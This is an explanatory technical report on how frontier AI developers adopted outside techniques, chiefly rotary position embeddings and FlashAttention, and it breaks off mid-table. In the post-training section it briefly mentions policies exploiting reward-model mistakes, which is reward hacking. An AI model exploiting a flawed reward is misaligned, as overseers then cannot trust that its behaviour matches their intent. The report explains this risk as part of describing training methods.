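# Techniques from academia and smaller labs later adopted by frontier AI developers

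## How a language model is built, and how to tell that a developer adopted an outside idea

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In this report, a *leading developer* is any company whose models were among the most generally capable at the date under discussion. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have built the most capable models for most of the past several years. Several parts of their models first appeared in papers from universities, start-ups or companies that were not leading developers when they published.

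Six of these *outside techniques* cover much of the work of building a model. Rotary position embeddings record the order of tokens, FlashAttention speeds up the central calculation, and multi-head latent attention saves memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing resources needed to adjust a finished model. Direct preference optimization and group relative policy optimization train a model on judgements of its answers.

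*Adoption* means documented use in a leading developer's model, training process or product; praise for a technique does not count. Documents can often show whether a company used a technique, but seldom whether its staff had already worked it out privately. That distinction matters for judging how much public research adds to what the leading companies know.

### One token's path through a transformer

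Nearly all of today's leading models are transformers, a design that came out of Google's work on machine translation. Earlier translation systems mostly read a sentence one position at a time. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) replaced this sequential processing with an operation called attention, which lets every position draw directly on every other.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives exact dimensions for a fairly recent transformer, gpt-oss-120b. The model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The example prompt, "The president of the united states in 2006 was", comes from Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). This section follows the prompt's last token, "was", through the model.

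The model's vocabulary has 201,088 tokens, and a table holds a row of 2,880 numbers for each. The program looks up the row for "was". This row, called the token's embedding, is the starting representation that the model's 36 layers revise in turn. Each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step, and each step adds its result to the representation rather than replacing it.

In the attention step, the layer multiplies the representation by three learned matrices to get three shorter lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The query encodes what sort of information would be useful at this position. The key encodes what sort a token can supply, and the value is the content it passes on. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and with $d_k$ as the length of each query and key, the formula is

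$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The layer takes the dot product of the query for "was" with the key of each token, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose there are only three tokens and the products are 16, 8 and 0. In gpt-oss-120b $d_k$ is 64, so the layer divides by its square root, 8, and gets 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function raises the constant *e* to each of these and divides each result by their total, which gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is the sum of the three tokens' values, each multiplied by its weight.

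Without the division, the first token would get more than 99.9 per cent of the weight. Dot products tend to grow with the length of the lists, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products push softmax into a range where training can barely adjust the weights.

A model that generates text also needs a mask, so that each token draws only on itself and the tokens before it. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form, which sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, making its weight zero.

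Every layer performs this operation many times in parallel with different matrices. Each parallel copy is called a head, and gpt-oss-120b has 64 query heads per layer. Another matrix combines the heads' outputs back into 2,880 numbers. The formula does not depend on a token's position, so a transformer needs another way to represent order. The 2017 design did this by adding a pattern of sine and cosine values to each embedding.

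The feed-forward step then works on each token separately. In the original transformer it was a pair of matrix multiplications with a simple non-linear function between them. OpenAI's model has 128 such networks, called experts, in every layer, and a small router picks four of them for each token. This arrangement is called a mixture of experts. The feed-forward steps contain 114.7 billion of the model's 116.8 billion parameters, but the model uses only about 5.1 billion parameters in total for each token.

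After the last layer, a final matrix turns the representation of "was" into one score for each of the 201,088 vocabulary entries, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, perhaps "George", appends it to the text and repeats the process.

### The key-value cache

Recomputing everything for each new token would waste a great deal of work. To choose the token after "George", attention needs only the newest token's query, but it needs the keys and values of all the tokens so far. Because of the mask, those earlier keys and values cannot change as the text grows, so the program stores them in a key-value cache. Each new token adds one entry per layer, and producing it requires reading the whole cache. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) describes this pattern as "write-once per token and read-forever".

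Tarasov and colleagues give the size of the cache in bytes as

$$2 \times L \times B \times T \times H_{KV} \times d_h \times b$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $B$ the number of texts in progress, $T$ their length in tokens, $H_{KV}$ the number of heads with their own keys and values, $d_h$ the length of each key or value, and $b$ the bytes per number. The 2 is there because the cache holds both keys and values.

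For one text at gpt-oss-120b's full length of 131,072 tokens, the stored keys and values take up 9.7 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Half of the layers use only the most recent 128 tokens, so a program that discards what those layers no longer need can reduce the total to about 4.8 gigabytes. These figures already reflect another saving by OpenAI, which made each group of eight query heads share one set of keys and values, leaving 8 key-value heads instead of 64. With 64, the same text would take nearly 39 gigabytes, even with the discarding. It would not fit on the single 80-gigabyte processor for which OpenAI sized the model, because the parameters alone fill about 61 gigabytes.

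The cache takes up memory and also slows generation. When a model trains or reads a prompt, it processes many tokens at once, and the processor's arithmetic speed is usually the limit. When the model generates text, Tarasov and colleagues note, the limit is more often how fast the processor can fetch the cache and the parameters from memory.

### Pretraining and post-training

Everything so far describes a model whose parameters are already good. They start out random, and the developer sets them in two stages.

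In pretraining, the model processes a huge body of text, and an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. OpenAI used trillions of tokens for gpt-oss-120b, and the training run took 2.1 million processor-hours. The result of pretraining is a base model, which continues text and does little else. Lambert gave the 2006 prompt to one, Llama 3.1 405B Base. It named George W. Bush, went on to the governor of Florida, and then produced what looked like fragments of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which had also been through the second stage, answered in two sentences and stopped.

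That second stage is post-training, which Lambert divides into three kinds of work. Instruction fine-tuning continues next-token training on examples of questions with good answers. Preference fine-tuning uses people's judgements of which answer is better. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model attempt problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics exercises. Post-training used to take little computation by comparison. Lambert puts it at about 5 per cent of the total for DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from early 2025. The share has grown a good deal since.

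The preference and verifiable-reward methods use three terms from reinforcement learning. A *reward* is a number that scores a response. It can come from a program that checks the answer, or from a reward model, a second network trained to predict human preferences.

A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. A language model is a policy, as *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (2026) explains. Reinforcement learning shifts the model's probabilities towards responses that earn more reward.

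The *KL penalty*, after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler, subtracts from the reward an amount that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the same model before this stage. Developers add it because a reward model makes mistakes, and a policy free to chase reward alone may learn to exploit them, a danger that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as the reason for the penalty. In symbols, with $r$ for the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, training tries to maximise

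$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average reward over the policy's own responses, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Some developers now omit the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples.

### Grades of evidence

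The strongest evidence that a leading developer uses an outside technique is the developer's own statement about its main model. The next strongest are, in order, the technical report or weights of another model it has released, the documentation of a product or fine-tuning service, public code, and third-party reports.

Of the five, only a statement about a main model bears directly on frontier systems, but it can reveal very little. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes what was then the company's most advanced model as a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer, and cites Vaswani and colleagues along with eight papers on mixtures of experts. That is firm proof of two design choices. The card also credits part of the model's improvement to developments in its architecture, but it doesn't name them or give the position-encoding method, attention variant or reinforcement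 learning algorithm. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page now lists newer main models, including Gemini 4 Argon, so even the proof of those two choices applies to an older model, from November 2025.

AI developers often disclose little. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, though the size of the drop is hard to interpret because the team changed both the indicators and the list of companies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were all in a middle group that averaged 36. A leading developer's silence about a technique is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't use the technique.

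Reports on other released models are far more detailed. For gpt-oss, OpenAI names rotary position embeddings and FlashAttention and cites the papers behind them. Outsiders can also check much of the architecture. In *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss*, Raschka went through the released code and compared it part by part with GPT-2, OpenAI's previous open-weight language model, from 2019. The matrix shapes and code show how a model computes but not which algorithm trained it, so outsiders usually have to rely on the developer's word about post-training methods.

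The larger gap is between the released model and the main one. OpenAI states that it post-trained gpt-oss with techniques similar to those for o3, at the time one of its main reasoning models, but "similar" allows for many differences. vLLM, a project that makes software for running language models, described Google's open-weight Gemma 4 family as sharing its research and technology with Gemini 3. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* identifies Gemma 4's attention variant and its form of rotary embedding, neither of which Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro mentions. But models that share research can still differ in basic design. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 is dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token, whereas Gemini 3 Pro is sparse.

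Product documentation shows that a company runs a technique for its customers. If a fine-tuning service offers direct preference optimization, the company's engineers have made it work on the company's own models. They may not have chosen it for the main model's post-training, though, because a service has to be simple and cheap for customers and an internal process does not.

Public code shows that someone at the company implemented the idea and thought it worth sharing. The repository rarely makes clear whether the code runs in every training job or is left over from an experiment.

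Reports from journalists, former employees or outside analysts sometimes contain information that no other document does. Their reliability depends on the reporter's access. Raschka, for example, bases his account of the gpt-oss architecture on code that anyone can read, but he labels as "pure speculation" his suggestion that leading developers' designs look alike partly because staff move between the companies.

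### Three histories behind an adoption

Even conclusive evidence that a developer uses a published idea does not show how it came to use it. The developer may have lacked the idea until its staff read about it, may have switched from another method that did the same job, or may have already had the same idea and never published it. A citation does not distinguish these cases, because a company that had found the method privately would still cite the public paper, as the only one available.

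Adoption is easiest to see when a developer switches methods. GPT-2 marked order by adding a learned list of numbers for each position, and gpt-oss uses rotary embeddings, so at some point OpenAI replaced one working method with another. Raschka's comparison cannot show when or why OpenAI switched, or whether its researchers had tried something like rotary embeddings before reading about them.

Some layers of gpt-oss look back only 128 tokens, a pattern known as sliding-window attention. OpenAI's model card attributes the pattern to GPT-3, and Raschka was surprised to find it in the GPT-3 paper when he checked. He traces sliding-window attention to the 2020 Longformer paper and credits the French company Mistral with making it popular, so an outsider could easily conclude that OpenAI adopted someone else's technique late. That mistake could be corrected only because OpenAI had published this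 much about the architecture of its main model in 2020.

If a company never published an idea, there is no such paper to go back to. Such unpublished ideas almost certainly exist. Lambert, who worked on the openly documented Tülu 3, writes of open groups "struggling to reproduce or even know of basic closed techniques". He is writing about post-training in general and does not tie any of the six techniques to a secret predecessor.

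It is hardest to establish that a developer lacked an idea, because that means proving an absence. The best available signs are indirect: an older model from the same company that handled the problem plainly worse, or an employee who later said the paper's idea was new to them. Earlier papers, patents and the recollections of people who were there can suggest that the developer already had the idea. How much these signs should change an estimate is a question of probability that only makes sense once all six cases have been described.

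The account of each technique ends with the same four facts: who published it, which leading developer first documented using it, the grade of that evidence, and any sign that a leading developer already had the idea.

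## Rotary position embeddings

The attention formula ignores position, so two tokens that trade places also trade outputs. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026) expresses this as $\mathrm{Attn}(PX)=P\,\mathrm{Attn}(X)$, where the rows of $X$ are the token representations and $P$ reorders them. On its own, attention would compute the same representation for "bites" in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". The mask that hides later tokens breaks this symmetry only coarsely, because it separates earlier tokens from later ones but does not measure distance.

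### Adding a position to each embedding

GPT-2 used a table with a learned vector for each position, and GPT-3 kept this design. The model adds row 137 to the embedding of the token at position 137. This is simple, but positions past the end of the table have no vector, and the model has to learn from examples that positions 137 and 138 are adjacent.

The original transformer computed its rows from a formula instead. For position $m$ it used the pairs of numbers

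$$(\sin m\theta_i,\ \cos m\theta_i),\qquad \theta_i=10000^{-2i/d}$$

where $i$ counts the pairs from zero and $d$ is the length of the embedding. Each pair behaves like a clock hand that turns by $\theta_i$ with every token. The fast hands separate neighbours, and the slow ones separate distant parts of a text. The dot product of the encodings for positions $m$ and $n$ is a sum of terms $\cos((m-n)\theta_i)$, so it depends only on the distance between them. The model never makes that comparison directly, though. It adds the encoding to the token's embedding, which leaves content and position mixed in every query and key, and training has to find a way to use the pattern.

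The distance between words usually matters more than their absolute position. An adjective relates to the noun after it in much the same way on page 1 as on page 40, so Google researchers tried to encode distance directly. In 2018 Peter Shaw and two of the transformer's inventors, Jakob Uszkoreit and Ashish Vaswani, added a learned vector for each distance to the keys and values. Google's T5 model replaced these vectors with single numbers. Each attention head learns its own number for each range of distances and adds it to its attention scores. Li notes that such methods usually have to process every pair of tokens, which makes them hard to combine with fast implementations of attention.

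### Rotating the queries and keys

Jianlin Su, a researcher at the Chinese company Zhuiyi Technology, wanted an encoding as simple as an absolute one that behaved like a relative one. Su (2021), in *Transformer Upgrade Path*, a blog post, started from a requirement. The encoding should be a function $f$ such that

$$\langle f(q,m),\,f(k,n)\rangle=g(q,k,m-n)$$

The product of a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$ may depend only on their contents and the distance $m-n$.

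Suppose first that the query and key have only two numbers each, and picture them as arrows on a plane. Their dot product is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Su's solution leaves the lengths alone and changes only the directions. If position $m$ turns an arrow by some angle $\varphi(m)$, the angle between query and key changes by $\varphi(m)-\varphi(n)$. That change has to be the same for every pair of neighbours, wherever they stand, so each step along the text must add the same amount $\theta$. The angle is therefore $m\theta$, and the encoding is a rotation:

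$$f(q,m)=R(m\theta)\,q,\qquad R(\phi)=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\phi&-\sin\phi\\ \sin\phi&\cos\phi\end{pmatrix}$$

Transposing a rotation matrix reverses the turn, so the two rotations combine into one:

$$(R(m\theta)q)^{\top}(R(n\theta)k)=q^{\top}R(m\theta)^{\top}R(n\theta)\,k=q^{\top}R((n-m)\theta)\,k$$

Only the difference $n-m$ is left.

Suppose $\theta$ is 1 radian per token and the query and key are both (1, 0). At position 3 the query becomes (−0.990, 0.141), and at position 1 the key becomes (0.540, 0.841). Their dot product is −0.535 + 0.119 = −0.416, which is cos 2. At positions 10 and 8 the rotated vectors are different, (−0.839, −0.544) and (−0.146, 0.989), but their dot product is still 0.122 − 0.538 = −0.416.

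Real queries and keys have more than two numbers, so the method splits them into pairs and rotates each pair at its own speed. The speeds follow the sinusoidal formula, with $d$ now the length of a query. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, $d$ is 128, so there are 64 pairs. The fastest pair completes a full turn in about 6 tokens and the slowest in about 54,000. Su also tried letting training adjust the speeds, found that they hardly changed, and kept them fixed.

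Each layer applies the rotation only to queries and keys. Values normally stay unrotated, because position should affect which tokens a head attends to, not what those tokens pass on. Rotation adds no parameters. It also works well with the key-value cache, because a key's angle depends only on its own position and the program can store the key already rotated.

Su also argued that scores tend to fall with distance, which fits the intuition that distant words matter less. The proof concerns an upper limit on the score, and Li points out that it doesn't guarantee a falling score for a particular query and key. In the example above, tokens two positions apart score −0.42, while tokens six apart score 0.96.

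### A blog post, a small paper and an outside test

Su had studied pure mathematics at Sun Yat-sen University. The post on rotation appeared on 23 March 2021, and a paper followed in April.

*RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) reported only small experiments, all run on two cloud servers with V100 graphics processors. On a standard test of English-to-German translation, the rotary model scored 27.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 27.3 for the original transformer. The team also put rotary embeddings into BERT, a Google model for analysing text, and its loss fell faster during pretraining. After fine-tuning, the rotary version beat the original BERT on three of six English tasks and lost on the other three. It won by 15 points on spotting duplicate questions, and its losses were by about 3 to 4 points. Differences that large in both directions are hard to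 attribute to position encoding alone.

The team also tested the model on long texts, using 8,964 sets of three Chinese court cases. The model had to judge which two cases in each set were more alike. The rotary model scored 68.3 per cent when the texts were cut off at 512 tokens, and a comparable model with learned positions scored 68.1 per cent. With 1,024 tokens, the rotary model scored 69.8 per cent. The team did not run the other model at that length, so the gain may come from reading more of each case. Su and colleagues said they could not explain why their model learned faster or did better on long texts.

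A large company could reasonably have ignored these results. EleutherAI, an open research collective whose members had read Su's blog, published better evidence on 20 April 2021, four weeks after Su's post. Its *Rotary Embeddings* compares the method with learned positions and with T5's distance scores in GPT-style models of two sizes. The figures below are losses on held-out text, which measure how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

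| Position encoding | About 150 million parameters | About 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Learned table | 2.809 | 2.240 |
| T5 distance scores | 2.801 | 2.223 |
| Rotary | 2.759 | 2.173 |

At the larger size, the rotary model learned about 30 per cent faster than the one with a learned table, and 10 to 20 per cent faster than the one with T5's method. The rotations added only 1 to 3 per cent to the running time. EleutherAI gives one result per configuration, and the larger models had been trained on only about 8 billion tokens. But the rotary model kept its advantage over both alternatives when the models grew tenfold, which is relevant to developers planning much bigger models. EleutherAI also published working code and used rotary embeddings in its own models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX.

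### From PaLM to gpt-oss

Google was the first leading developer to document its use of the technique. Its April 2022 paper on PaLM, a large language model, appeared about a year after Su's post, and Google must have settled the design before publishing. According to Li, the paper gives performance on long sequences as one reason for choosing rotary embeddings over absolute and relative ones. Li's survey is a secondary source written with help from OpenAI's Codex, but EleutherAI also lists PaLM among the models that made the method popular.

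Meta used rotary embeddings in LLaMA in 2023, and most open-weight models since then have done the same. BLOOM, an open multilingual model from 2022, instead used ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens.

OpenAI switched from learned position embeddings to rotary embeddings sometime between GPT-3 in 2020 and gpt-oss in 2025. The 2023 GPT-4 report does not help date the switch more precisely because it does not describe the model's architecture. Li's table of documented position encodings lists no Anthropic models.

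### Stretching a model to longer texts

A rotary model has no fixed table of position embeddings, so in principle it can read a text of any length. In practice, early ones failed abruptly on texts longer than those they were trained on. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) tested the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, which Meta had trained on texts of up to 2,048 tokens. The model's perplexity (*e* raised to the power of the loss) on a collection of books was 7.2 at 2,048 tokens and more than 1,000 at 4,096.

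The attention score between two tokens is a sum of 64 waves of different lengths. Training keeps that sum reasonable at the distances found in the training texts but does not limit it at longer ones. Chen and colleagues at Meta fitted curves of this form to random points and found some that stayed roughly between −1 and 1 inside the training range but passed 8,000 outside it. By the frequency formula, 23 of the 64 pairs do not complete a full turn in 2,048 tokens, so longer texts produce angles that did not occur in training. Simply continuing to train on longer texts worked poorly. After more than 10,000 batches, the length the model could use had grown only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens.

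Their alternative, position interpolation, squeezes the new positions into the old range. If $L$ is the original length and $L'$ the longer one, then

$$f'(x,m)=f\left(x,\frac{mL}{L'}\right)$$

In a model stretched from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, token 6,000 gets the rotation that used to belong to position 1,500. Many tokens now have fractional positions, which rotations can represent but a table of position embeddings could not. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, a version stretched to 32,768 tokens had a perplexity of 6.8 at that length. On 2,048-token texts, perplexity rose only slightly, from 7.20 to 7.23.

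Just before releasing its paper on interpolation, the Meta team learned that a blogger called kaiokendev had published the same idea, using it to extend a model's context from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens. The two seem to have found it independently. Anyone following only public work would have thought the idea came from a hobbyist, but Meta had already tested it on models of up to 65 billion parameters. If Meta had not published its paper, its later use of interpolation would have looked like adoption of kaiokendev's idea.

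Interpolation slows every pair equally, which makes neighbouring tokens harder to distinguish. In a model stretched sixteenfold, the fastest pair turns by only a sixteenth of a radian from one token to the next. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) write in *YaRN* that outputs began to degrade beyond about eightfold stretching, even after fine-tuning. Meta's perplexities, however, were still improving at sixteenfold, though perplexity averages over all tokens and can hide damage to particular skills.

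A remedy appeared on Reddit in 2023, in a forum for people who run language models on their own computers. A user called bloc97 proposed slowing the slow pairs a lot and the fast pairs hardly at all. With $s=L'/L$ as the stretching factor and $b$ as the base of the frequency formula, normally 10,000, the change is

$$b'=b\,s^{d/(d-2)}$$

When LLaMA's context window is extended fourfold, the new base is about 40,900. The fastest-rotating pair of dimensions keeps its speed, and the slowest rotates at exactly a quarter of its old speed. The post called the method "NTK-aware" after the neural tangent kernel, a theory of how networks learn. Results based on that theory suggest that networks have trouble with fine detail when their input lacks rapidly varying components.

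This worked much better than interpolation on a model with no fine-tuning, but worse after fine-tuning, because some pairs still turned slightly past the angles they had reached in training. Another Reddit user, emozilla, suggested raising $s$ only as the text grows, so that short texts are not distorted. This requires caching the keys before rotation, since every token's angle changes whenever $s$ does.

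Companies were using the methods in these posts within months. Peng and colleagues report that Alibaba's Qwen 7B used emozilla's version, and that Meta's Code Llama used the NTK-aware method by raising the base to 1 million. Meta called the change "adjusted base frequency", so its researchers may have developed it independently.

The two Reddit users appear to be Peng and Quesnelle themselves, since the contact addresses on their paper begin with "bloc" and "emozilla". By then they were at Nous Research, a start-up, and their co-authors came from EleutherAI and the University of Geneva. Their method, YaRN, treats each pair according to $r$, the number of turns it completes within the original length. A weight $\gamma$ rises in a straight line from 0 at one turn to 1 at 32 turns, and the new frequency is

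$$\theta'=(1-\gamma)\frac{\theta}{s}+\gamma\,\theta$$

In LLaMA this leaves the 17 fastest pairs unchanged, slows the 23 slowest by the full factor $s$, and blends the two treatments for the 24 in between. The limits of 1 and 32 came from trial and error on Llama models.

YaRN also sharpens attention. It divides every score by a number $t$ before the softmax, where

$$\sqrt{1/t}=0.1\ln s+1$$

For sixteenfold stretching, the formula multiplies the scores by about 1.6. The team fitted the formula to LLaMA's perplexities and did not derive it from theory. Applying it adds no overhead, because the program can build the factor into the rotations.

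Peng and colleagues used YaRN to extend Llama 2's context window from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens in 600 steps of fine-tuning, on text no longer than about 64,000 tokens. Extending the older 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to about 32,000 tokens took 128 processor-hours. They reported that Meta's interpolation run took 640 processor-hours to reach half that length.

The YaRN paper concludes that its method has "no downsides" compared with interpolation. Its benchmarks mostly support that, though they do show a loss compared with the unstretched model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25 per cent, the original LLaMA scored 35.7. After sixteenfold stretching, it scored 25.9 with interpolation and 30.0 with YaRN. The frequency blend without the sharpening scored higher than either, at 32.7. Llama 2 lost much less, falling from 43.8 to 41.7 after a 32-fold extension.

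### Newer models that rotate less

Recent open-weight models still use rotary embeddings, but many apply them to only part of the network. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 uses ordinary attention in only some layers, and in those it rotates only part of each query and key. Its rotary base is 10 million, a thousand times the base Su used. The published settings allow a context of 262,000 tokens, or about a million with YaRN. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, rotates 64 numbers in each query and key and leaves 192 unrotated, a split that goes back to DeepSeek's latent attention.

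Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, moves furthest from rotary embeddings. According to Li, its attention layers add no explicit position information to their queries and keys. The model gets information about word order from other layers, which carry a running memory that fades as the text goes on. Because there were no rotations to rescale, its developers could continue training on texts of up to a million tokens without interpolation or the methods that succeeded it.

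A model can work without explicit position information partly because of the causal mask. The first token can attend only to itself, while the hundredth can attend to a hundred tokens, and this difference affects their representations in ways that later layers can use. *HoPE* (2025) cites several studies that found models learn absolute position this way.

Rotation can also add more overhead than EleutherAI's tests suggested. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*, a 2026 paper by Chen, Yue and colleagues from Huawei and Nanyang Technological University, describes the overhead as "non-negligible", especially in image and 3D models, where positions have more than one dimension. The researchers rewrote the operation as matrix multiplication, which suits AI processors better, without changing what it computes.

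This evidence does not show what the leading developers do now. PaLM is four years old, and the model card for Gemini 3 Pro does not mention position encoding. Li leaves the entry for Alibaba's unpublished Qwen3.8-Max blank, even though earlier Qwen models all use rotary embeddings. The same caution should apply to Google's models.

### Whether Google already had the idea

Su and colleagues at Zhuiyi published rotary embeddings, and Google was the first leading developer to document using them, in the PaLM paper. That paper is the strongest grade of evidence because it is a developer's own statement about its main model. The evidence for OpenAI is one grade lower because it comes from gpt-oss, which is a separate release from OpenAI's main models.

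No document suggests that Google had rotary embeddings before Su published them. Google did have other ways to encode distance, including the relative position vectors it published in 2018 and the biases that T5 adds to attention scores. Adam Roberts, Sharan Narang and Noam Shazeer worked on both T5 and PaLM. If they had known of rotary embeddings when they designed T5, they would have had good reason to test them, and EleutherAI's figures suggest that they would have liked the result. Google most likely replaced a working method of its own with a better one from outside.

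Any of these groups could have worked out the mathematics. *RoFormer* cites a 2020 paper in which Benyou Wang and colleagues encoded word order with complex numbers, which Su also used to derive the rotation.

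## FlashAttention

FlashAttention computes the same formula as standard attention, apart from small rounding differences, but moves far less data inside the processor. Tri Dao, then a doctoral student at Stanford, published it with four colleagues in May 2022. Dao and a changing group of co-authors have since rewritten it three times, mostly to suit newer chips.

### Two kinds of memory

In *FlashAttention*, Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) worked mainly with NVIDIA's A100, a graphics processor (GPU) used to train language models. Its main memory, called high-bandwidth memory, holds 40 to 80 gigabytes and transfers 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second. The chip itself contains a much smaller and faster memory called SRAM. Each of the A100's 108 processing units has 192 kilobytes of SRAM, about 20 megabytes in all, with a combined speed of around 19 terabytes per second.

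A GPU program, called a kernel, loads numbers from the large memory, computes with them on the chip and writes the results back. Multiplying two big matrices takes many arithmetic operations per number loaded, so arithmetic speed determines how long it takes. Softmax takes few operations per number, so the processor spends most of its time waiting for data.

Standard attention runs several kernels in a row. The first multiplies the queries by the keys and writes the scores to the large memory. The next reads the scores, applies softmax and writes the weights back, and another reads the weights and multiplies them by the values. For a text of $N$ tokens, the scores and the weights are both $N \times N$ matrices.

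These matrices are much larger than attention's inputs and outputs. One of the team's tests used the dimensions of GPT-2 medium, with 16 heads and 64 texts of 1,024 tokens each. At two bytes per number, the scores for a single layer take up about 2.1 gigabytes, compared with about 0.5 gigabytes for the queries, keys, values and outputs together. The standard method writes and reads the large matrices in full, and separate kernels for masking add more reads and writes.

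Many researchers had tried to make attention more efficient by approximating it, for example by skipping most pairs of tokens. Dao and colleagues observed that many of these methods reduced the arithmetic but ran no faster, because their designers had largely overlooked memory traffic.

### Computing softmax in blocks

To avoid storing the scores, a kernel has to work on a few tokens at a time and discard their scores before moving on. Softmax makes this difficult because each weight depends on the whole row of scores. Programs also first subtract the row's largest score from every score, and the largest may be the last one in the row. The subtraction cancels out in the division, but without it a score of 89 would produce a number too large for the usual 32-bit format.

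The solution is to keep three running quantities for each query: the largest score so far, $m$, the sum of the exponentials, $\ell$, and the sum of the values weighted by those exponentials, $o$. When a new block arrives with scores $s_j$ and values $v_j$, the kernel updates them as follows:

$$m'=\max\left(m,\ \max_j s_j\right)$$

$$\ell'=e^{m-m'}\ell+\sum_j e^{s_j-m'},\qquad o'=e^{m-m'}o+\sum_j e^{s_j-m'}v_j$$

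The factor $e^{m-m'}$ shrinks the old sums to match the new maximum if the new block contains a larger score, and is 1 otherwise. After the last block, the output is $o/\ell$. The 2022 code divides by the running sum after every block instead of once at the end, which takes more computation but gives the same answer.

Suppose a query has scores of 2 and 1 in the first block and 4 and 0 in the second, and the four values are the single numbers 10, 20, 30 and 40.

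| Step | Maximum | Sum of exponentials | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first block | 2 | 1.368 | 17.36 |
| The same sums, multiplied by $e^{2-4}=0.135$ | 4 | 0.185 | 2.35 |
| After adding the second block | 4 | 1.203 | 33.08 |

The output is 33.08 divided by 1.203, or 27.5. An ordinary softmax over all four scores gives weights of 0.112, 0.041, 0.831 and 0.015, and the weighted average of the values is again 27.5.

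FlashAttention's kernel loads a block of keys and values into SRAM and goes through the queries, also in blocks. The blocks are small enough for the queries, keys, values and outputs to fit in SRAM together. For each pair of blocks, the kernel computes the scores on the chip, updates the running quantities and discards the scores, so it never stores the full score matrix.

Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each number in the calculation affected the loss. The standard method saves the matrix of weights for this pass. FlashAttention saves only the output and the final $m$ and $\ell$ for each query, and recomputes the weights block by block. This increases the number of matrix multiplications in the backward pass from four to five.

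One step of the backward pass seems to need a whole row of weights at once. With $P_{ij}$ for the weight that query $i$ gives to token $j$, $O_i$ for the query's output, and $dP_{ij}$ and $dO_i$ for their gradients, it uses the sum

$$D_i=\sum_j P_{ij}\,dP_{ij}=dO_i\cdot O_i$$

The right-hand side is a dot product of two short vectors, so the kernel can compute it without the row. Programmers had long used recomputation to save memory, even though it made programs slower. Here it also saved time, because the chip could recompute the weights faster than it could fetch them.

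### How much time it saved

Let $d$ be the length of each query and key, and $M$ the number of values that fit in SRAM. Dao and colleagues prove that the number of reads and writes to the large memory grows as

$$\text{standard: }\Theta(Nd+N^2)\qquad\text{FlashAttention: }\Theta\left(\frac{N^2d^2}{M}\right)$$

A block of keys and values fills a fixed share of SRAM, so there are about $Nd/M$ blocks. For each block, the kernel goes through all the queries, moving about $Nd$ numbers, so the total traffic is about $N^2d^2/M$. If $d$ is 64 and SRAM holds 50,000 numbers, $d^2/M$ is about 0.08, so FlashAttention should need roughly a twelfth as much traffic as standard attention, ignoring constant factors. The amount of arithmetic still grows with the square of the text's length, but the extra memory grows only linearly.

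The team also proved that no exact method can improve on this growth rate for every size of SRAM. The proof relies on the extreme case in which SRAM can hold all the inputs, because any method must still read them. It does not rule out a better method for the small SRAM of a real chip.

In the GPT-2 medium test, on an A100, the forward and backward passes together gave these results:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
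|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billions of operations) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Traffic to and from the large memory (gigabytes) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

FlashAttention did 13 per cent more arithmetic than standard attention but finished in less than a fifth of the time. In another test, larger blocks in the forward pass reduced both memory traffic and running time, up to a block size of about 256, beyond which other factors such as arithmetic limited the speed. This is good evidence that memory traffic caused the delay.

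The gains for whole models were smaller, because attention is only part of the work. On eight A100s, the team trained BERT-large to a fixed accuracy in 17.4 minutes on average, against 20.0 minutes for the NVIDIA code that had set the speed record in MLPerf 1.1, an industry benchmark. For GPT-2, the size of the improvement depends heavily on the baseline:

| Training time in days | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
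|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's version | 9.5 | 21.0 |
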